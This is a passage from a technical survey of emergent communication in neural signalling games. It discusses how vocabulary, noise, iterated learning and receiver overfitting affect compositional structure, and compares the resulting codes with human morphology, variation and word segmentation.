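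The other 16 unambiguous codes for four objects are also regular if the objects are described by a different pair of attributes, such as colour and whether the object is "matched". *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) generalises this argument. If every combination of values is equally common, it stays equally common after any reshuffling of the labels. The data therefore don't favour colour and shape over other attributes, and training can lead to a code based on them only if something else does, such as the inputs, the networks or the training error.

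In one experiment by Kuciński and colleagues, the code's compositional structure came from the receiver's targets. The receiver normally had one output for colour and one for shape. When the researchers replaced these with two artificial labels, each a random mixture of colour and shape, the networks developed codes that were compositional for the artificial labels, and so not for colour and shape.

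### Vocabulary and memory

A large vocabulary lets networks name every object arbitrarily, so a small one might force them to reuse symbols. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with a question game. An answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. A questioner has to find out two of the three. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. All versions reached 100% on the training objects, but they differed greatly on new ones:

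| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased after each round | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer could form 4,096 pairs of answers for 64 objects. It mostly ignored the questions and used the pairs as names, and one object could have several names. For example, both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 stood for a filled red triangle. The protocol had a lot of variation, but its poor results on new objects suggest that it had little structure.

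Twelve answer symbols were exactly enough to give each value its own symbol, but the answerer instead used its two replies jointly to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so the second reply could not be interpreted without the first. Erasing the answerer's memory prevented this, because each reply could then depend only on the object and the current question. With four symbols, the two replies had only 16 combinations, one for each pair. Symbol 1 came to mean blue in reply to the colour question and triangle in reply to the shape question, a case of homonymy that the question always resolves.

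Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together in the last version, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The test was also small, with about 13 objects (a fifth of 64) and six possible tasks for each, or about 78 cases.

Tight vocabularies also make training harder. Kuciński and colleagues found it less stable with 16 messages for 16 objects than with 25.

### Channel and network capacity

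A compositional code needs longer messages than an arbitrary one but less of the networks' memory. For five colours and five shapes, Resnick and colleagues count 6 bits and 10 stored entries for a compositional code, against 5 bits and 25 entries for an arbitrary one. They therefore predicted that networks that were too small would fail to learn any adequate code, and that networks that were too large would memorise the training inputs without needing structure.

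One study tested networks with about 72,000 to 1.5 million adjustable weights on inputs with a million possible combinations of values, using messages of 19 to 25 bits. It found a lower limit on network size. Below about 366,000 weights, some runs failed to cover the full range of inputs, while almost all larger networks succeeded. Larger networks could also cover the full range with messages shorter than 24 bits, which is possible only with a code that isn't fully compositional.

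The experiments did not show the upper limit. Only a few networks memorised their training data, and the pattern was the same in a smaller game with four attributes. Resnick and colleagues suggest that even their largest networks may have been too small to memorise everything, or that the networks' architecture may favour composition.

These experiments don't show how capacity affects variation, because residual entropy doesn't measure synonymy. Synonyms were possible, since four bits per attribute give 16 patterns for ten values. In Conklin and Smith's experiments, larger networks developed more varied protocols without generalising worse.

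### The form of the input

A sender that starts from pixels has to learn to distinguish attributes such as colour and shape, which an attribute list already separates. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments with attribute lists, topsim reached at most 0.26. They also trained networks on computer-generated pictures of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, at different positions and on different floors. The image-processing layers started untrained and learned only from the game.

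| Game | Distractors | Different messages | Success on new pictures | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both see the same picture | 19 | 1,068 | 93.6% | 0.13 |
| B: both see the same picture | 1 | 13 | 93.4% | 0.006 |
| C: object in a different place for the receiver | 1 | 8 | 85.7% | 0.07 |
| D: like C, with colours and shapes balanced | 1 | 5 | 89.9% | 0.06 |

In game A, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. Position was useless in game C, and the messages mostly described colour. In game D, the five messages corresponded perfectly to the five remaining colours. The two objects a receiver must choose between differ in colour 80% of the time. A receiver that knows only the colour is right in all of those cases and guesses correctly in half of the rest, for a total of 90%, almost exactly what the networks achieved.

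Game D's protocol is very easy to interpret, but its topsim is only 0.06 because the score also depends on shape, position and floor colour, which the messages leave out. With only one distractor, the sender has little reason to mention more.

The choice of distractors also affects which meanings share a message. In the experiments with attribute lists and messages of up to five symbols, concepts with the same message had a median similarity of 0.43 when the distractors were random and 0.17 when they were things that tend to appear together in photographs, such as sheep and goats. In the second case, the sender had to distinguish sheep from goats but could use the same message for less related things.

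A small positive topsim is weak evidence that training produced structure. Lazaridou and colleagues found that even untrained networks produced somewhat similar messages for similar concepts, because neural networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs.

The list and picture experiments also used different objects and distractors, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the input's form. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) gives a closer comparison, using networks that had to communicate the numbers of two kinds of object. Over generations of learners, codes with topsim above 0.6 came to dominate when the input was an image or a concatenation of the two numbers, but they did not develop with a third, also symbolic, format that the paper calls a "bag".

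### New learners

Chaabouni and colleagues found, using frozen senders, that new receivers learn compositional protocols faster. If training keeps adding new learners, protocols that are easy to learn should have an advantage.

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested whether replacing the receiver during training makes a protocol more compositional. Their senders described combinations of eight colours and four shapes, using messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. They trained each sender for 300,000 steps and, in one of two conditions, replaced its receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 steps. Average topographic similarity (topsim), a measure of compositional structure, rose to 0.59 over 1,000 runs with replacements and fell to 0.51 without them. Communication succeeded about 97% of the time in both conditions.

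Li and Bowling attribute the effect of replacing the receiver to the sender's entropy bonus. An untrained receiver guesses, so success drops to 20% and the sender earns little reward. The bonus then matters more, and the sender tries new messages, some of which are easier to learn than the old ones. With half the bonus, replacing the receiver had little visible effect. Replacement also helped less when the sender had ten receivers and Li and Bowling replaced them one at a time, because success never fell far. When they replaced all ten at once, topsim again reached 0.59. A temporary increase in variation therefore seems to help make the final code more regular.

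Li and Bowling also print two complete protocols that clearly show how variation affects the score. The protocol from training with replacements has a topsim of 0.97. The first symbol of each message gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The only synonym is an alternative symbol for circles, which appears only in the message for a yellow circle.

The other is the most structured protocol that emerged without replacements, with a topsim of 0.83. Here the first symbol gives the shape and the second the colour:

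| Shape | First symbol | Where the sender uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | *b* | All colours |
| Square | *c* | Black, grey, pink, yellow |
| Square | *h* | Blue, green, purple, red |
| Star | *e* | Black, green, grey |
| Star | *a* | Blue, purple, yellow |
| Star | *d* | Pink, red |
| Triangle | *g* | All colours |

Every symbol has a single meaning in its position, except in one message that stands for both green and pink triangles. This protocol is clearly compositional, and synonyms account for most of the loss in its score. It has no paraphrases, however, because Li and Bowling decoded greedily. It came from the best of 1,000 runs, and the average score was 0.51, so the average protocol may have had much less structure.

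#### Iterated learning

Ren and colleagues replace both networks and let each new pair learn from the previous one. This is a neural version of iterated learning, a method from research on language evolution. Each generation has three phases:

1. **Learning.** A new sender trains on pairs of inputs and messages from the previous sender. A new receiver then learns from the new sender.
2. **Interaction.** The two play the referential game, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
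3. **Transmission.** The sender produces messages for the inputs, and these become the training data for the next generation.

The length of the first phase is crucial. A new sender learns regular patterns faster than exceptions, so early in training its messages are more regular than the data it learns from. If training continues, it learns the exceptions too and loses this added regularity. After about 80 generations, average topsim was 0.20 when the sender trained for 100 rounds, 0.94 with 1,500 to 2,000 rounds, and 0.84 with 8,000.

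Ren and colleagues then held out 8 of the 64 objects. Success on these objects was 84.7% when they replaced both networks in every generation, 59.8% when they replaced only the sender, 9.4% when they replaced only the receiver, and 13.6% when they replaced neither. Harmless synonyms would not by themselves stop a receiver from understanding new combinations, so the gain in topsim probably reflects more than the loss of synonyms. Few synonyms can remain, since even two for each value would lower topsim to well below 0.94.

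Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between topsim and success on held-out objects across runs with different amounts of learning, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation. However, Ren and colleagues deliberately included learning phases that were too short or too long, which could have lowered both topsim and success without one causing the other.

#### When some meanings are more frequent

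In these experiments every object was equally common. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* uses another version of iterated learning and varies how common the meanings are. Meanings and signals are 16-bit strings, and each learner sees a few hundred examples out of 65,536 possible meanings. When all meanings were equally common, the language became almost perfectly compositional within about 20 generations.

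The experimenters then made the frequency of each meaning inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common meaning made up about 9% of draws and the second most common half as much. The language still became compositional, but its most frequent meanings took much longer to follow the general pattern. Learners see these meanings often enough to memorise irregular signals for them, while the signal for a rare meaning survives transmission only if it follows the rules.

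When the skew applied to single bits of meaning, by contrast, compositionality hovered around 0.4 and learners almost never reproduced their teacher's signals exactly. The rarest bit equals 1 in only about 3% of meanings, so learners see few examples of how to express that value. These experiments have only as many signals as meanings, so the irregularity is not paraphrase.

### Overfitting of the sender to the receiver

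A sender and receiver that train together can become so well adapted to each other on the training inputs that their code works badly elsewhere. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show that the training error in the reconstruction game has two parts:

error = H(X|M) + average over messages m of D(ρ\*(·|m) ‖ ρ(·|m))

Here ρ(·|m) is the receiver's distribution over inputs after message m, and ρ\*(·|m) is the distribution that an ideal receiver would have. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal receiver. The second, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual receiver is from ideal.

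Harmless paraphrase raises the co-adaptation loss, because the receiver has to learn several forms from the same amount of data, but it does not raise the information loss.

Rita and colleagues trained agents on only 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes of ten possible values. The information loss fell almost to zero on both training and test objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on the test objects, which is overfitting. To counter it, they trained a new receiver after every update of the sender and stopped training it when its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. They also tried remedies that needed less computation, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small.

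| Training of the receiver | Accuracy on new objects | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, alongside the sender | 58% | 0.22 |
| With weight decay | 72% | 0.25 |
| With weight decay, without layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 |
| Fresh receiver, stopped early | 95% | 0.39 |

Accuracy here is the share of attributes that another newly trained receiver gets right, so the improvement is in the sender's code and not just in the original receiver. Training the fresh receivers for too long made both accuracy and topsim fall again. Ordinary training consistently reached this overfitted range, where topsim varies little between runs. Rita and colleagues think this may be why Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between structure and generalisation.

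Even the improved protocols were far from regular. With ten symbols for six attributes, a sender could encode the attributes regularly in six positions and fill the other four at random. Such a code would have a topsim of about 0.76 if distance is the number of positions that differ, and probably somewhat less with the edit distance that Rita and colleagues used. Random filler alone is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 0.39, but synonyms and free order could also have lowered it.

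On photographs, stopping the receiver early helped most when training data were scarce. With 1% of a celebrity photo dataset, accuracy rose from 39% to 69%, and with 1% of ImageNet it rose from 51% to 64%. Topsim did not rise with these gains.

### Noise in the channel

Noise can favour composition because a damaged message in a regular code is still partly right. In the regular toy code, *ac* means red circle. If noise changes *c* to *d*, the receiver reads *ad* as red square and gets one attribute wrong. In the entangled code, *ac* also means red circle, but *ad* means blue square, so the same change makes both attributes wrong. If each symbol has a 10% chance of changing, the average number of wrong attributes is 0.20 for the regular code and 0.28 for the entangled one.

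Kuciński and colleagues prove a general version for protocols with as many symbols as values, as many positions as attributes, and a different message for every object. As long as the noise is not too strong, the codes that minimise a penalty on the number of wrong attributes are exactly the compositional ones. The result depends on partial credit, because if only a completely correct answer counted, all these codes would do equally well, since any damage turns one object's message into another's.

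Their experiments with pictures of four shapes in four colours were less idealised. With messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of five, topsim was already 0.79 without noise, partly because the receiver had separate outputs for the two attributes. It rose to 0.87 at a noise level of 0.1, then declined as more noise made learning harder. Accuracy fell steadily as noise increased.

The timing of the noise also mattered. Topsim reached 0.85 when training began without noise and a level of 0.15 was introduced after 200 updates, and 0.90 when the noise was introduced after 2,700 updates. Starting without noise is a mild form of staged training, in which networks first learn an easier version of the task. Korbak and colleagues used another form in 2019, training agents on simpler subtasks first.

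The proof leaves no spare messages. Kuciński and colleagues warn that in other settings noise might favour error-correcting codes, which use extra symbols to protect the content and need not be compositional. Two experiments from 2025 gave different answers about what networks do with spare symbols:

- Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, masked random symbols in ten-symbol messages about photographs. The messages became redundant, so that the receiver could identify the picture from only part of one. The protocols also worked at other noise levels and without noise.
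- Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, used messages of up to two to five symbols and either masked symbols or deleted them. They expected more redundancy and did not find it. Some noise levels made the sender's messages more compositional, depending on the type of noise and the input, but this structure did not always survive in the damaged messages that the receiver got.

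The different training rewards may explain the disagreement. Vital and colleagues rewarded only the choice of the right picture and gave the sender ten symbols without penalty. Klamra and colleagues included an error for each attribute, which resembles the partial credit in the proof, and added a small penalty for length. An experiment that varied only the reward and the length penalty could test this.

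### Redundancy is not paraphrase

Klamra and colleagues illustrate redundancy with "How old are you?" and "What is your age?", but these are paraphrases, two messages with the same content. A single message is redundant when it has extra symbols, so that the receiver can lose part of it and still recover the content. A sender that always describes a red circle as "red red circle circle" is redundant in this second sense but never paraphrases.

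Paraphrase and redundancy both use up spare room in the channel:

L log₂|V| = I(X;M) + H(M|X) + (L log₂|V| − H(M))

The left side is the channel's capacity, and the last term is the unused part, which information theory calls redundancy. For a given amount of information, more paraphrase leaves less redundancy.

Suppose a sender uses three binary symbols to say whether an object is red or blue, and the receiver interprets two or more zeros as red and any other message as blue. One sender always uses 000 for red and 111 for blue. Another picks at random among the four messages that the receiver interprets as the right colour.

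| | Always 000 or 111 | Random choice among four |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variation for the same colour | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Unused capacity | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Errors without noise | 0% | 0% |
| Errors if each symbol flips 10% of the time | 2.8% | 13.6% |

Without noise, both senders earn the same reward. With noise, the sender that paraphrases makes almost five times as many errors, because a single flip can turn a message like 001 into one that means blue. Noise should therefore discourage a sender from varying its messages in this way, even while the receiver learns to understand many forms of each. Paraphrase needs to be measured separately in the sender and the receiver, because the receiver can understand forms that the sender rarely or never uses.

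## Comparison with natural language

No human language is perfectly regular. English has synonyms and irregular verbs, and one Spanish ending can express person, number and tense together. So a protocol that is not perfectly regular may be unstructured, or it may be irregular in the ways human languages are. To tell which, we can compare its units, inflection, variation and message length with those of human languages.

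### Words made of meaningless symbols

Human languages combine a small set of meaningless sounds into words, and words into sentences. The linguist André Martinet called this double articulation. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, illustrate it with the word "apple", which refers to a round red fruit although the letters a, p, l and e have nothing to do with one.

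Words also follow a statistical pattern, which the linguist Zellig Harris described in the 1950s. The next sound usually gets easier to guess as a word goes on, and harder again once it ends. Ueda's slides *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages* (2023) illustrate this with the word "natural". Almost any letter can follow "n", only "l" can follow "natura", and after "natural" the next letter is uncertain again.

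Harris proposed counting how many different sounds can follow each opening stretch of a sentence. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* explains this with "he's quicker". If 14 sounds could follow the first two sounds, 29 could follow "he", and no more than 29 could follow "he's", there would be a boundary after "he". The modern version replaces the count with branching entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol a after the string s:

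h(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

Word boundaries tend to occur where h rises. Suppose a protocol has two colour words, *ab* and *cd*, and two shape words, *ef* and *gh*, and puts colour first. For the message *abef*, the entropy is:

| Symbols so far | Possible next symbols | Branching entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | *a* or *c* | 1 bit |
| *a* | *b* | 0 bits |
| *ab* | *e* or *g* | 1 bit |
| *abe* | *f* | 0 bits |

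The entropy rises after *ab*, so the procedure divides the message into *ab* and *ef* without knowing anything about colours or shapes.

Ueda, Ishii and Miyao applied this procedure to invented protocols in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (2023). Their networks had only eight symbols, too few to give every value its own when an attribute had many values. The entropy behaved in some ways as it does in human languages, falling on average as a message went on but rising and falling within individual messages.

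But the procedure will also divide up a string typed at random. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao therefore tested whether the segments acted like words:

- Objects with more attributes should get messages with more boundaries.
- Attributes with more values should lead to more distinct segments.
- Topsim should be higher when it compares whole segments than when it compares single symbols, because words have meanings and letters don't.

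The protocols failed all three tests, and Ueda, Ishii and Miyao concluded that they lacked meaningful words.

#### Training for predictable messages

Ueda and Taniguchi suspected that the training objective was responsible, because it does not reward the networks for making any symbol predictable. They gave the receiver a language model that learns to predict the next symbol of each message, and added a penalty for the sender. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Havrylov and Titov used to make their messages more like English, but here the language model learns the agents' own protocol.

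With this change, protocols had more boundaries when objects had more attributes, and more distinct segments when attributes had more values. Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that the receiver needs about one surprising symbol per attribute to identify the object, while the penalty keeps the other symbols predictable. This produces a pattern of surprises like the one at the start of human words.

The third test still failed. Topsim improved for both symbols and segments, but more for symbols. Ueda and Taniguchi speculate that the segments may have "spelling variation". If red is sometimes *ab* and sometimes *ad*, the messages *abef* and *adef* differ in one symbol out of four but in one segment out of two, so spelling variation would lower topsim more when segments are the units.

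Their penalty does little to discourage such variation. Once the language model matches the sender's overall distribution of messages, the average penalty equals the mutual information I(X;M). A sender that chooses at random between two spellings of red conveys the same amount of information as a sender with one spelling, so it receives the same penalty.

#### Disagreement about the test

Gilberti, Storks and Dai reject the topsim criterion in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*. They wrote a code in which every value has its own fixed string and a message joins the strings for its values. The code has words, but it fails the test because its topsim was lower for segments (0.362) than for symbols (0.611). With correct boundaries, its topsim for segments would have been close to 1, because changing one attribute would change exactly one segment.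 The segmentation procedure must therefore have put many boundaries in the wrong places.

Gilberti and colleagues propose dividing bosdis for segments by bosdis for single symbols. A ratio above 1 means that segments track attributes better than symbols do. Invented protocols pass this test on average, so Gilberti and colleagues believe that these protocols have humanlike boundaries. However, random codes also pass, with an average ratio of 3.4 for Harris's procedure, because their bosdis for symbols is almost zero and any chance improvement produces a large ratio.

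Neither test settles whether a protocol has words. The two counting criteria are better evidence because the same segmentation procedure produced the expected pattern for protocols trained with Ueda and Taniguchi's penalty but not for those trained in the usual way.

The ratio test also has trouble with human languages. Gilberti and colleagues tested 50 samples of Spanish verb forms and 50 of Arabic. Up to 76% of the Spanish samples passed, but at most 8% of the Arabic ones did. Arabic verbs place vowel patterns between the consonants of a root, and a procedure that looks for unbroken strings can't separate the pattern from the root. A protocol that fails the test may therefore have discontinuous units, like the "s_ng" in "sing" and "sang". Gilberti and colleagues found a possible example in which *e*'s scattered through the message seem to mark one value.

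### Inducing morphemes

Harris's procedure uses only messages, whereas the algorithm in Boldt and Mortensen's *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* also uses their meanings. The algorithm, CSAR (count, select, ablate, repeat), counts how often strings and meanings occur together, selects the most informative pair, removes it and starts again.

For example, the synonym toy code uses *ac* for a red circle, *ed* for a red square, *bc* for a blue circle and *bd* for a blue square. The strongest pairs are *b* with blue, *c* with circle and *d* with square, at 1 bit each. After CSAR removes them, only *a* and *e* remain, each in a message about a red object, and CSAR records both as words for red. It recovers the whole dictionary, although the code's topsim is only 0.71. It would recover the free-order code's dictionary just as easily.

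The entangled code shows that the algorithm's main weakness is never revising a choice. It starts by matching *c* with circle and *d* with square, which leaves *a* and *b* with no information about colour. It can't then record *ac* as "red circle".

Boldt and Mortensen also tried CSAR on human language. It found "ed" for the past tense and "re" as a prefix in English words broken into letters. Using captions of photographs, it matched "bicycle" and "bike" to bicycles, "animals" to both cows and sheep, and "skier" to a person and skis together. So it finds synonymy, ambiguity and combined meanings in English too.

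They then applied it to five invented protocols. In two, the inputs were lists of attributes. The other three came from Mu and Goodman's picture games, where the sender describes a single picture, a set of pictures, or a concept that the receiver sees in different pictures.

| Inputs | Morphemes found | Symbols per morpheme | Values per morpheme | Synonymy | Homonymy | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
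| Four attributes, four values each | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Single picture | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Set of pictures | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Synonymy here is the entropy of the forms for a given meaning, and homonymy is the entropy of the meanings for a given form. Most morphemes express one value, and many consist of several symbols, as human words do.

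Among the five protocols in this table, those with fewer values per morpheme tend to have lower topsim (rank correlation 0.7). Boldt and Mortensen point out that five protocols are far too few to establish a trend, but these results provide no evidence that topsim measures the structure seen in the morphemes.

The dictionary sizes are less encouraging. With four attributes of four values each, a regular code would need 16 morphemes to describe all 256 objects. CSAR found 223, nearly one for each object. Many are probably rare or mistaken, but even weighted by frequency, the dictionary is as varied as one with about 112 equally common morphemes. In the single-picture game, the average meaning has the equivalent of eight equally common forms, and the average form has about three meanings. A code can therefore have few values per morpheme and still map forms to meanings very loosely.

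Some entries from the concept game also look unlike English. The forms for "not gray", "not blue" and "not yellow" were 3 6, 7 7 and 4 5. All three English phrases contain "not", but the forms share no symbol that could mean it.

### Looking for rules by position

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) takes a simpler approach. ASRD groups messages by the value of an attribute and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It treats positions that vary together as a combination, then ignores positions that never change in any group and reports the remaining patterns as rules.

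Ten senders and ten receivers were trained on images of two shapes in different arrangements. In one version, seven of the ten positions in every message were constant, so only three could carry information. ASRD found patterns for whether the shapes were filled and for some particular shapes, but none for how they were arranged. The receivers chose the right image only 24% of the time, which fits a protocol that leaves out much of the scene.

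The same system did much better on photographs of people, animals and round objects, with about 95% accuracy. However, topsim was very close to 0, and some senders seemed to use whole messages for single concepts. One used 4 18 18 4 4 18 4 for "skateboarding" and different combinations for other values. Vanderplaetse and colleagues call this protocol holistic. It resembles a language with spelling but no phrases, since 4 and 18 act like letters in one long word.

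ASRD would miss many kinds of human variation. In the synonym toy code, it finds no rule for red because two messages about red things, *ac* and *ed*, differ in both positions. It also finds no rule for blue in the free-order code. For the shape images, Vanderplaetse and colleagues discarded messages that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a given combination, which removed rarer paraphrases before the analysis. ASRD can therefore help people read a fairly regular protocol, but finding few rules does not show that a protocol lacks parts.

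### Inflection and fusion

Gilberti and colleagues made a more direct comparison by scoring verbs in human languages with the same measures. In many languages a verb form expresses a root, a tense and a person. Often a single ending expresses several grammatical features, which linguists call fusion. The Spanish ending *-amos*, for example, marks first person, plural and present tense. Languages rarely fuse the root itself with a grammatical feature, though English does in "went".

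Gilberti and colleagues designed a game in which networks had to communicate one of 42 roots, one of two tenses and one of three persons, using messages of nine symbols from a vocabulary of eight. They compared the protocols with the Spanish and Arabic verb samples and with codes they wrote by hand.

| Code | Topsim |
|---|---|
| Hand-written, separate strings joined together | 0.63 |
| Hand-written, separate strings interleaved | 0.62 |
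| Hand-written, with fusion | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.00 |
| Invented protocols, average of eight | 0.25 |
| Best invented protocol | 0.51 |
| Spanish and Arabic verbs | A range that includes 0.51 |

Most invented protocols scored below the human languages. But the human languages also scored far below 1, and even the perfectly regular code reached only 0.63. One reason is that the code's words have several symbols, so one pair of words may differ in a single symbol and another pair in all of them, even though the difference in meaning is the same for both pairs.

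The hand-written code with fusion, which is systematic but assigns strings to combinations of values, scored about the same as the average invented protocol. An average of 0.25 is therefore compatible with quite a lot of structure, although the similar scores don't mean that the two have the same structure.

A simplified example shows how ordinary features of human grammar lower topsim. Suppose there are 42 verbs, two tenses and three persons, and each verb and ending is a single symbol. A regular code has separate symbols for tense and person. A second code has one ending for each combination of tense and person. A third divides the verbs into three equal classes, each with its own set of endings, much as Spanish has *-amos* for *-ar* verbs and *-emos* for *-er* verbs.

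| Code | Symbols to learn | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tense and person | 47 | 1.00 |
| Fused endings | 48 | 0.71 |
| Fused endings, three verb classes | 60 | 0.39 |

The third code is easy to describe and has only 13 more symbols than the regular one, but its topsim is less than half as high. About 98% of pairs of meanings involve different verbs, so topsim depends almost entirely on whether similar endings go with similar tenses and persons. The drop should be smaller for real Spanish, because the endings of its verb classes share many letters. For example, *-amos* and *-emos* differ in only one.

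#### Which attributes fuse

Gilberti and colleagues measured fusion with their version of topsim that merges pairs of attributes. Merging tense and person gave the highest score in six of the eight protocols, so the networks seem more likely to fuse small attributes. If all three pairs were equally likely to score highest, tense and person would do so in six or more protocols only about 2% of the time.

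Gilberti and colleagues think tense may fuse with person more than with the root because this adds fewer symbols. Two tenses and three persons need five symbols if kept separate and six if fused, whereas fusing 42 roots with two tenses would raise the number from 44 to 84. Arabic followed the same pattern in 78% of samples. Only 30% of Spanish samples did, while 48% showed the most fusion between root and tense, perhaps because a verb's class affects its endings.

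Merging tense and person did not raise topsim on average for the protocols with three attributes. The mean change was −0.008 (standard deviation 0.028). Topsim should fall by more than that in a protocol with no fusion, so Gilberti and colleagues infer some fusion. Their evidence is stronger for a game with 42 roots and three two-valued attributes, where merging the best pair raised topsim by 0.04.

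Human languages also entangle attributes, which matters when interpreting entanglement scores. But they mostly do so where there are few combinations. Six fused verb endings are much easier to memorise than an entangled code for 100 colours and 100 shapes.

#### Pronounceable messages

In another experiment, Gilberti and colleagues imitated the limits of the human voice by numbering the symbols and penalising the sender for putting two even or two odd symbols next to each other. The messages became easier to compress into a few recurring strings, and the average number of strings per message fell from 3.26 to 2.34 in the verb game. Gilberti and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of pronouncing some sounds together may help explain why human languages mostly build words by joining continuous pieces.

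A simpler explanation, also given in the paper, is that the rule makes messages more compressible just by reducing the number of possible messages. Average topsim in the verb game was 0.14 with the penalty, no higher than without it, so the penalty did not make these protocols more regular by that measure.

Receivers did not need continuous pieces. A new receiver learned a hand-written code with interleaved strings as quickly as a code with continuous strings, in about five passes through the data, while the code with fusion took 29 passes. Gilberti and colleagues note that people find continuous pieces easier, so a human preference for them may have no equivalent in these networks.

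### Variation and what it depends on

People rarely choose between forms at random. Uriel Weinreich, William Labov and Marvin Herzog argued in 1968 that variation is a structured part of a language and depends on both grammar and social factors. Labov found, for example, that shop assistants in New York pronounced the *r* in "fourth floor" more often in expensive department stores than in cheap ones.

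Grammar can also determine which form a speaker uses. Spanish puts *a* before an object that refers to a particular person but usually not before one that refers to a thing. Two forms that seem equivalent also usually differ in nuance. "Buy" and "purchase" describe the same event, but "purchase" is more formal. Dwight Bolinger argued in the 1960s that a difference in grammatical form always brings a difference in meaning, and Adele Goldberg later made a version of this idea a principle of her theory of grammar.

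Learners help create this order. In a 2010 experiment, Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott taught adults an artificial language with two plural markers that alternated unpredictably. Individual learners largely reproduced the variation. But when each learner's output was used to teach the next learner, the choice of marker gradually came to depend on the noun, even when both markers survived.

#### Measuring whether variation is conditioned

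The same question can be asked of an invented protocol. Let W be the form that the sender uses for a value v, and let C be some feature of the context, such as the shape of a red object. The share of the variation that the context explains is

I(W;C|v) / H(W|v)

In the synonym toy code, the form for red has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the shape removes all of it, so the share of entropy removed is 100%. In the free-choice code, the sender picks *a* or *e* for red at random, regardless of shape, so the share is 0%. Conklin and Smith's synonymy measure gives the two codes the same score, so it doesn't separate forms chosen by a grammatical rule from forms chosen at random.

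Under greedy decoding, each input has only one message, so the whole input always explains 100% of the variation in form. A useful test has to check whether something simpler than the whole input predicts the form.

One protocol that Li and Bowling printed allows a small comparison with verb classes, in which the verb determines the ending. Similarly, the protocol has two symbols for squares and three for stars, and the choice depends on the colour. But in Spanish, knowing one form of a regular verb helps to predict its other forms. In Li and Bowling's protocol, knowing which symbol a colour takes with squares removes only 0.06 of the 1.56 bits of uncertainty about its symbol with stars, so a learner would have to memorise nearly every case.

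This example covers only eight colours and one protocol, but it illustrates a difference worth testing for in larger protocols. Variation in human language often follows classes that a learner can reuse, whereas a network may settle on a separate arbitrary choice for each combination.

#### Evidence of sampling noise

Some variation in protocols looks like a by-product of training methods, such as Havrylov and Titov's Gumbel-softmax temperature and the entropy bonus that many experimenters give the sender. Ueda and Taniguchi's penalty also contains an entropy bonus, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls as the sender's messages for each object become more varied.

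In experiments so far, chains of learners have affected networks and people differently. Ren and colleagues' most successful chains of networks ended with few synonyms of any kind, whereas Smith and Wonnacott's human participants kept more than one marker and made the choice between them predictable. A closer comparison would start a chain of networks with random synonyms and measure in every generation how predictable the choice between them is.

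Frequency also affects variation in human languages. Sevestre and Dupoux (2025) point out in *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication* that the most frequent words often do not follow regular patterns, as with irregular verbs. The iterated-learning simulations with unequal frequencies showed a similar effect.

Variation may also depend on the speaker. In the photograph game of Vanderplaetse and colleagues, ASRD found between 17 and 25 rules for different senders in one version of the system. The senders therefore did not all use the same protocol, although the receivers understood all of them about equally well. Whether these differences are like dialects depends on how much the senders' dictionaries overlap, which can't be inferred from the number of rules.

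Human speakers also choose between synonyms according to their social class, audience and attitude, but most signalling games have no equivalent of these factors. Two forms for red can't differ in politeness or formality, because nothing in the game rewards either. Exact synonyms in such a protocol therefore reflect the task's lack of these distinctions, and are weak evidence about what networks would do in a richer task.

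### Short forms for frequent meanings

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. This makes speech more efficient because short words take less effort. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether the protocols neural networks invent follow the same pattern.

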